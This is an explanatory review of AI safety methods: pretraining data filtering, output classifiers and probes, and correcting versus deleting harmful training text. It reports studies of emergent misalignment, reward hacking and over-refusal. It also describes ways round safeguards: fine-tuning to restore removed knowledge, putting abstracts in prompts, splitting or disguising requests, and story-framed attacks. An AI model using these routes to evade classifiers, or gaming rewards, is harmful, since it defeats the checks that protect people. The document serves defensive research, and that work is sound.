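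O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Other open studies of the question at the time had used models with fewer than 2 billion. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A large language model reads 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and lists their key terms.
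2. A program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, at almost no cost.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates the probability that each contains unwanted knowledge. Its training examples include ordinary biology papers, so that it learns to tell the two apart.
4. The program deletes every document that scores above a threshold.
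5. The developer trains a new model on what remains.

The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so a classifier score of about 1% was enough to remove a document. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a cruder version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

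| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

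Guessing would score about 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing when they had to judge each option without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of this remaining advantage may come from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original questions. The researchers had removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but they may have missed some.

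### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the developer left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the unwanted papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models still resisted learning the material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, for example, trains adapters to scramble the model's internal signals on dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

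O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, and note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That figure probably overstates the difficulty of getting this kind of text, since it includes the cost of writing the tests, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. Truly hazardous text would be harder to obtain.

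An attacker can also skip the training and put the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That point is less reassuring when the model does the searching, as many AI agents now do.

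O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not from picking up tendencies such as toxicity, which require no specialised knowledge.

### The price of deleting

Deleting a whole document because of one unwanted passage also removes its useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. If a travel memoir contains a paragraph on treating malaria, the model can still learn from the rest of the book. Their classifier labels each token, and the training program either ignores the model's errors on unwanted tokens or replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

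The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more biology than filtering documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

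Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, even though large models can learn from the few examples a filter misses. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from English pages that quoted a few French sentences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. The models in both studies were small, and nobody has published such a comparison at the size of a frontier model.

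Mislabelled text is another difficulty. Rathi and Radford could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, but this deleted more harmless text. *DETER* (2026) notes that a rival method, SGTM, can do better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. SGTM confines the unwanted knowledge to a reserved set of weights during training, which the developer can remove afterwards.

The objection that filtering takes too much computing is weaker before a model is trained than afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the most demanding filter took 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, a small addition for a developer who is about to train one anyway. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to train again, which takes about 120 times as much computing as the filtering did. Filtering also requires large datasets and access to the training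 process, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), whereas anyone with a revision engine can fix a gap by typing a sentence.

### Scoring prompts and answers

An output filter is easier to change than the model because it is separate. A classifier can also check the prompt before the model starts, which saves the computation needed to write an answer, but it has to predict what the model will write. Checking the finished answer gives the classifier more evidence but makes the user wait. Most commercial systems show text as the model writes it, so developers also score partial answers for harm and stop the model when the score gets too high.

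Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind at Anthropic, trained to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the signals the main model has already computed. After each token *t*, the probe calculates

$$z_t=\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

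Here **ψ**<sub>t</sub> is the list of internal signals, **w** and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The program uses a running average of *z<sub>t</sub>* so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer.

Suppose each new average is half the old one plus half the latest score, and the program acts when the probability passes 0.9. If the average is −4 and one token scores 6, the average rises to 1. This gives a probability of 0.73, so the answer continues. If the next token also scores 6, the average rises to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97, so the program acts.

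Partial answers make the probe harder to train, because each label applies to a whole exchange. "I know which car is yours" might open a threat or an offer to return lost keys, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the points where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm, so it can score the opening low and raise the score when the threat appears.

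When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the program combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier.

### Misses and false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent people. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set the threshold for a filter that screens prompts for cyberattacks by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security 2. Because attacks are very rare, the researchers preferred to miss some rather than annoy ordinary users.

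The table compares the selected probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify prompts, and to a more sensitive probe that reacts to the highest-scoring tokens.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sensitive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 44.0% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
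| Misses, plainly worded attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Misses, conversations that turn malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% | 3.9% |

The sensitive probe catches nearly all the disguised attacks but is unusable on long documents. The selected probe misses more than 40% of the attacks told as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

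Even a false-alarm rate below 1% has a surprising consequence when harm is rare. Let *r* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The probability that a blocked prompt really was harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+f\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose one short prompt in 10,000 is a plainly worded attack. In a million prompts there are 100 attacks, and the selected probe catches 91 of them. It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 7,000. If the program blocked everything the probe flagged, almost 99% of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

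A second classifier helps a great deal. If it cleared 99% of the flagged innocent prompts and kept 90% of the flagged attacks, about 70 innocent prompts and 82 attacks would remain flagged. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, when they often misclassify the same prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, which makes them a better pair.

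### The newest published figures

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measured this as a share of all queries, though *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips, describes it as the share of *harmless* queries refused. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, a million queries would contain 100 harmful ones and the system would flag 500, so at least 400 of the flagged queries would be harmless. Still, that would inconvenience very few people.

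| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

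An attack counts as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's 2025 system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the company now estimates an increase of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The claims about refusals and robustness are weaker. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the system published in 2025, but its own measurement of an older system is only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final system failed once in about 198,000 attack queries. At the previous design's failure rate, 1.7 failures would have been expected, so the two could easily be equally robust. Testers outside the bounty programme also broke that previous design on all the target questions, though this took considerable effort and automated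 tools.

Google similarly found that its selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a full language model used as a classifier. Using the probe but consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error overlap.

*Exstill* reports that OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what a slower classifier should examine. The slower classifier sometimes runs in parallel to avoid delaying the answer, so a user could presumably see harmful text before the check finishes.

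### Filtering together with safety training

Developers use filtering alongside training a model to behave well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes both for an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Before pretraining, the company removed duplicate text, sexual content and personal data. This was much less filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did, because the company leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

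Most of the safety work came afterwards, on a separate copy of the model:

1. A model reads the company's safety policy and writes several reasoned answers to each request.
2. A judge discards answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrites the reasoning so that it does not recite the policy, and the copy trains on the result without seeing the policy.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the copy for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.
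5. A final stage of training combines this copy's behaviour with that of another copy trained for ability.

Reinforcement learning made the copy 8.3% better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. The final stage reversed about half of that gain and most of the loss. On the company's own test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If redirections count as refusals, its Youden's J is about 0.70.

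Beam also scored 52% on the text questions of a virology test where experts scored 21.1%. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but the result suggests that general data cleaning left a great deal of sensitive knowledge in the model. Reflection AI considers the added risk limited because comparable open models contain as much of this knowledge. If Beam resembles earlier models, though, someone who downloads it could use a modest amount of fine-tuning to remove its refusals while leaving the knowledge intact.

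### Harm in harmless parts

There is also a theoretical objection, which no improvement in classifiers can fully answer. Suppose that a harmful text *h* can be put together from parts,

$$h=g(a_1,a_2,\dots,a_n)$$

and that the user can do the assembly *g* himself. Suppose also that every part has innocent uses. A filter that judges each part separately must then either allow them all, which gives the user *h*, or block at least one, which denies it to everyone who wanted it for a good reason. For example, a man could ask for a friendly line telling a neighbour that he recognises his car, and in another conversation for a sentence about the price of tyres. Both answers are harmless, and a perfect classifier would let both through.

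Attackers already disguise harmful requests in ways that a classifier may miss if it checks only the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, and others that tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings.

The researchers responded by having the filter read the answer together with the prompt, where the disguise is often visible. Serious failures then fell from 13 in 695,000 attack queries to 2 in 226,000, although these counts are small. Disguises also make the model less competent. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. Since one reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that reduce it even less.

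Reading the whole exchange doesn't help when a user splits a request across separate conversations. A company could look for patterns across everything a user asks its model, with some loss of privacy, but it could not see what the user asked a competitor's model.

A better answer is to accept that harmless parts can be combined into something harmful, but question how much this matters. Someone who knows which parts to request and how to combine them already has much of the expertise that the filter was meant to withhold. Splitting a difficult laboratory procedure takes a lot of skill, unlike splitting a threat about tyres. The argument also doesn't favour rewriting over blocking, because a corrector that reads one draft at a time would leave the same harmless parts unchanged. Data filtering is less vulnerable because the model cannot supply a part it never learned, although it can still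 help assemble parts that the user provides.

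## Should harmful training text be corrected or deleted?

A developer who finds a threatening letter about loud music and a parked car in the training data can delete it or correct it. A corrected version keeps these details but either replaces the threat with an acceptable sentence or adds an explanation of why the threat is wrong. Deletion takes less work and is common practice. One argument for correction is that deleted text often contains something useful. Another is that a model that has never seen threats in training may respond badly when a user brings one up.

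Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour correcting harmful training text when the problem is how a model behaves, but the evidence for deletion is better when the problem is dangerous technical knowledge.

### Rewriting the web before training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that they had first scored for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two classifiers scored each document, and the higher score counted, so that less harm would slip through. The score determined what happened next:

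- Text with a score of 0 stayed as it was.
- For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rephrased the text, explained why the subject was sensitive, and tried to make every sentence safe to read on its own.
- For scores of 4 and 5, a language model wrote a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. A further step turned these dialogues into educational articles, which the researchers call moral education.

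In the paper's example of rephrasing, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The passage printed in the paper omits the date, the town and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Rephrasing should keep the information that deletion loses, but here it kept only some of it.

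The researchers then gave every model safety training, after which attacks almost never succeeded. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and attacked them again to test how well each model's safety lasted, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safeguards.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
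| Safe text and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting all text with a score of 1 or more left the model less safe than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained on no unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Refusals and moral lessons give the model practice that the raw web doesn't offer, so the fall from 33.6% to 20.0% measures the value of extra safety examples. The fairest comparison between deletion and correction is 43.8% against 33.6%, though the deletion was extreme. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), which reused the scoring instructions, notes that these instructions treat financial advice without a disclaimer as mildly unsafe. A developer who deleted only threats and abuse would lose far less text and might not see the same rise in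 attack success.

Maini and colleagues also tried leaving harmful text in place and labelling it. They inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, so the model learned to associate the marker with harm. While the finished model writes, a program can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with this method, but about 30% of the time when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

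The paper is inconsistent about side effects. Its introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### Continuing a text that has begun badly

If a developer rewrites whole documents, the model rarely sees a harmful beginning. Users can still supply one, and the model then has to continue it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, therefore leave the beginning alone and try to improve only what follows. Their method has four steps:

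1. A program splits each training text into a beginning and the next 128 tokens.
2. A rewriter, itself a language model, copies those tokens if they are safe and otherwise writes a safe continuation.
3. The model in training writes continuations of its own.
4. A judge scores the candidates for safety and quality, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

In the neighbour's letter, the beginning might end at "I know which car is yours". The original goes on to mention the price of tyres, while a good rewrite might offer to leave a note on the windscreen next time instead of ringing the bell at two in the morning. The model would learn to continue harmlessly from text that was leading up to a threat.

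The researchers trained the rewriter to leave safe text unchanged, much as Ji and colleagues trained Aligner to leave good drafts alone. The rewriter received a reward of 1 for copying safe text exactly and 0 for changing it. For unsafe text, the reward was the average of the rewrite's safety and quality scores. They needed this training because the Llama model they started from tended to refuse to rewrite unsafe text.

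Correction raised the average score of a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights on five safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1. Further training on a cleaned collection of web text left the score at 77.0. The comparison strongly favors correction for a model that has already learned from unfiltered text, but it doesn't show what deleting harmful text from the start would have achieved.

Rewriting also contributed less to the improvement than the description of the method suggests. For the model that scored 91.1, the judge chose among the original text and 16 of the model's own continuations, with no rewrites included. Training directly on rewrites, without a judge, raised the score to about 85.

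Rewrites had a larger effect when the researchers trained a model from scratch, raising the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7. But these models wrote badly, and a judge preferred their continuations to the original Llama model's in less than 3% of comparisons. Another variant of the method degenerated into meaningless text that still counted as safe.

### Why toxic text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation of why exposure to harmful text could make a model easier to correct. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal signals, and it has more concepts than it has room for, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how far a concept *i* is entangled with the others:

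$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf v_j\right|$$

Each **v** is a direction of length 1, and the formula gives the largest overlap. Suppose toxicity points along (1, 0) and politics along (0.8, 0.6). The overlap is 0.8, so pushing the signals five units away from toxicity also pushes them four units away from politics. In small artificial models, a concept became less entangled as researchers gave the model more examples of it. A model trained on plenty of abusive text may therefore have a more distinct direction for abuse, which an engineer can suppress with less damage to everything else.

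To test this, Li and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They then tried several remedies, including steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hostile statements about minorities.

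| Remedy | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but with every remedy it became less toxic than a model trained without the posts and given the same remedy. Weak steering left the 4chan-trained model less toxic than strong steering left the clean one, and did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, steering became less effective again.

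Li and colleagues overstate their results when they claim to have settled whether developers should filter toxic text. They used small models and scored toxicity with Perspective, the classifier with a record of misjudging text about minorities. The benefit also depends on the remedy staying in place. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and get a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Preference training changes the weights themselves, so it can't be left out in this way, although further fine-tuning may undo it.

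### The same rows, deleted or corrected

In the pretraining studies, the corrected and filtered datasets differ in many ways. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) avoids these other differences by correcting or deleting the same examples. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harming people.

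Epifano's training data consisted of 6,849 medical questions with bad answers and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano randomly selected a quarter of the medical examples (1,712) and made three versions of the data. The first kept the selected examples, the second omitted them, and the third replaced their bad answers with ones of similar length and tone, written by a language model told to correct the advice. Everything else was the same, including the number of training steps. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times on each version, with different random starting points, and asked each resulting model 56 open questions, 20 times each. An AI judge measured the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

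| Share of bad rows treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With no treatment, the misalignment rate was 28.5%. Correcting half of the bad rows halved it, while deleting half barely changed it. The advantage of correction over deletion is uncertain when 10% of the bad rows are treated but clear at 25% and 50%. At 25%, it is 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2).

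Part of this gap could come from keeping the number of training steps equal. Deletion shrinks the dataset, so the model goes over the remaining rows more often. With a quarter of the bad rows deleted, it trains on a bad answer about 5,900 times, compared with about 5,100 times when those rows are corrected. Another of Epifano's tests suggests that this matters little. It replaced the deleted rows with answers that people had written on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The model then trained on as few bad medical answers as in the corrected version, yet 26.3% of its answers were misaligned, almost the same as after deletion alone. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a modest effect remains possible.

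The experiment also leaves most of the bad answers in the training data. About 3,400 remain even after the largest deletion, which is evidently enough to misalign the model. This is realistic for a developer whose classifier misses many bad answers. A developer who can find nearly all of them has much less need to correct them, because deleting them leaves ordinary data.

### What makes a correction work

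Epifano also tested whether rewording the bad answers would help even if the advice stayed bad. When a language model paraphrased a tenth of them this way, the share of misaligned responses was 29.6%, slightly higher than with no treatment. Correcting the same answers gave 24.8%, and replacing them with the correct answers from the original dataset gave 25.1%. This suggests that the corrections helped because of their content, although three training runs are too few to rule out a small benefit from paraphrasing.

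It is less clear whether corrections must answer the same questions that received bad answers. When Epifano deleted the selected quarter and added correct answers to 1,712 *new* medical questions, the misaligned share was 23.1%, about midway between the results for deletion alone and correction. A second batch of three training runs confirmed that adding the new answers worked better than deletion alone, but the gap between this method and correction remained uncertain.

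Human-written Stack Exchange answers about bicycles made almost no difference, but an AI rewrite of the same answers lowered the misaligned share to 21.8%. Telling the rewriter to be careful and avoid harm had no measurable further benefit. Perhaps AI-written answers resemble the model's own earlier style and so move it back towards its earlier behaviour.

Epifano concedes that the results may show the value of more good data as much as the value of correcting particular examples. This weakens the claim in the title, but the practical advice still holds because correction replaces a bad example with a good one, while deletion only removes it. A judge also scored the model's answers to new medical questions 12.9 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when a quarter of the rows were corrected than when those rows were deleted.

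The ranking held in other settings. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, correcting a quarter of the rows beat deleting them by 5.1 points. With bad financial advice in place of medical advice, the difference was 14.9 points. Epifano also trained a model on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it properly. Deleting a quarter of those examples left the model's reward-hacking score unchanged, while replacing them with honest work lowered it by 21.0 points. This was slightly less than the 21.3-point drop Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for success.

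This is the best direct comparison so far, but it is small. Epifano worked alone and did three training runs per condition, using models with 12 and 14 billion weights. Most experiments changed only a very small adapter on a single layer. AI judges scored all the answers, although three judges from two companies agreed on nearly all the main comparisons in the medical and financial tests. Dubiński and others, whom Epifano cites, found that a model can pass these 56 questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data, but Epifano did not test for that.

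### Repair after the damage

Corrections can also come after a model has trained on the harmful text. Epifano took models that had trained on all the bad medical advice and trained them for another 107 steps, about an eighth of the original length.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrections of the bad answers | 2.4% |

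When Epifano mixed the same 1,712 corrections with the remaining bad answers, the misaligned share fell only to 19.5%. The corrections worked better as a final training stage, probably mostly because that stage contained no bad answers to counteract them. Correct answers to new questions worked just as well, so a developer who knew the general subject of the harmful training examples could repair a model this way without identifying the examples themselves.

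The repaired models still gave worse medical answers than the original model. The gap was 10.5 points for models repaired with corrections of the bad answers and 12.8 points for those repaired with answers to new questions. Epifano does not establish whether the bad tendency is gone or would return with further training.

### When deletion works

Epifano's results might suggest that deleting examples does almost nothing to improve behaviour, and other work that Epifano summarises partly supports this. Lee and others ranked the fine-tuning examples of the model OLMo 3 by how much each seemed to contribute to seven of its behaviours, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For six of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The researchers suspect that the model could already behave in these ways and that fine-tuning only drew the behaviour out, in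 which case almost any of the remaining examples could do the same.

Engels and Nanda found that dropping a small group of prompts from a Gemini model's training data had almost no effect on two of the three traits they studied, but replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's answers removed both traits. Xiao and Aranguri found that swapping the preferred and rejected answers in training pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only in the largest of three interventions.

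Deletion worked for Lee and others when the harm came from a distinct source, a block of risky financial advice mixed with ordinary chat. It also worked for Reddy and colleagues when none of the examples looked harmful. Fine-tuning on such examples can still make a model less safe, but a classifier that reads the text can't detect them. Reddy and colleagues instead look at each example's gradient, the change to the weights that training on the example would cause. An example whose gradient resembles that of an unsafe answer pushes the model toward unsafe behavior, even if its text looks harmless.

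A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Reddy and colleagues compress it, in each layer ℓ that they use, to two short lists of numbers, **u** and **v**. The similarity between a training example *z* and an unsafe answer *r* is then

$$s(z,r)=\sum_{\ell}\left(\mathbf u_\ell(z)\cdot\mathbf u_\ell(r)\right)\left(\mathbf v_\ell(z)\cdot\mathbf v_\ell(r)\right)$$

If the two products in one layer are 0.8 and 0.5, that layer adds 0.4 to the score. If either product is 0, the layer adds nothing. To save time, the method uses only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the units that contain its layers. It processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

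The researchers removed the 20% of examples most similar to a collection of unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. They then attacked each model with harmful requests containing an added string of characters optimised to break its safeguards. For comparison, they also removed the 20% of examples rated most harmful by an AI judge using the scoring instructions from *Safety Pretraining*.

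| Model | Attack success, all examples | After the judge's deletions | After deletions by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient-based deletion also beat random deletion on all three models, with little loss of general ability. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 22%, is relative and corresponds to Qwen's fall of almost 11 points. All three models remained easy to attack.

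The deleted examples included failed runs of code and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct examples may teach a model to comply at once, but they stress that they have not established this. Either way, such examples would be hard to correct, because a correct sum about apples, for instance, contains no bad advice for a rewriter to replace.

In contrast, Epifano found that an AI judge reading the text chose better rows than a gradient-based ranking, for a few dollars. The ranking did very well in development but no better than chance on new groups of examples. The two results are compatible because a reader can recognize bad medical advice but not whatever is wrong with the arithmetic in Tulu 3. A developer could use a judge to find rows to correct and gradients to find rows to delete.

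### Knowledge and conduct

One way to reconcile the evidence is to delete dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and correct bad conduct, such as threatening people. The usual reason for treating them differently is that a model may need to recognise bad conduct to avoid it, but has no need to recognise every step of a weapons recipe.

Correction is less suited to removing harmful knowledge, because a rewrite can keep the dangerous facts. Maini and colleagues designed their rephrasing to preserve facts, so a rephrased recipe could still be followed. They turned the most harmful texts into refusals instead. Deletion has a better record. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models were harder to teach the material that the filter had removed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information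 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online notes, O'Brien finds these positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI and calls for more public research.

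Rathi and Radford tested the claim that a model has to know about harm in order to refuse it. Models trained with their token filter, which removed medical knowledge, learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model. They had expected filtering to make refusals harder to teach, as earlier research on toxic language had found. One possible reason for the result is that medical questions look unfamiliar to a filtered model, which makes them easy to distinguish from other questions. So a model doesn't seem to need technical knowledge to decline a technical request. Filtering may still make it harder to teach a model to refuse toxic language, because a threat can consist entirely of ordinary words, and a model that has seen few threats may not recognize one.

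Learning to recognize harm can't fully explain why a model's conduct improves, though. A judge found clearly bad advice in fewer than 1% of Epifano's corrected answers, so the model can learn little from them about what harm looks like, but it does get more practice in answering well. Reddy and colleagues also improved conduct by deletion alone. Correcting bad conduct is sound advice where the fault is visible in the text, but the usual reason, that it teaches the model to recognize harm, is only partly right.

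The distinction between false knowledge and careless conduct has better support, from one of Epifano's side experiments. Bad medical advice involves both. Epifano left all of it in the training data and added AI-written answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The share of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 22.7%, about two-thirds of the improvement from correcting a quarter of the medical answers. The quality of the model's medical answers rose by only 3.3 points, compared with 17.3 after the medical corrections. The model applied good conduct learned from the added answers to other subjects, but it needed medical examples to learn medical knowledge.

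Many real texts combine malice with dangerous instructions. For example, a forum post might boast about ruining a neighbour's car and also explain precisely how to disable its brakes. Deleting the whole post would lose an example of spite that the model could learn to answer well, but a faithful rewrite might keep the instructions. A token filter like Rathi and Radford's could remove the instructions, and a rewriter could then correct the rest.

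## Should a risky answer be rewritten, refused or blocked?

A model will sometimes be about to give a risky answer, however carefully its developer treats the training data. Refusing the request or blocking the answer with an output filter loses whatever would have been useful in the answer. Rewriting keeps the useful part but may leave some of the harm in. The choice is easy for the note to the neighbour, because the threat is a separate sentence and the rest works without it. It is harder for what researchers call dual-use requests, where the same details make an answer both useful and dangerous. For example, an apprentice locksmith and a burglar might both ask how to open a certain lock without a key.

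People dislike bare refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants imagine a harmless or malicious motive for a question and then rate the answer. Partial answers, which gave only general information, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with bare refusals. But participants liked full answers best even when their assigned motive was malicious, so satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing, so a user may not realise that she should look elsewhere.

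Giving a reason for a refusal also helps. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants judged refusals less harshly when the model explained them, while the number of refusals made no significant difference overall. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results. So an output filter that shows only a short notice probably annoys people more than one that explains why it blocked the answer.

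### Training a model to write the permitted version

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completions, a method it had used to train GPT-5. The model learns to write the permissible version of an answer from the start instead of revising a draft, so the user doesn't have to wait for a corrector.

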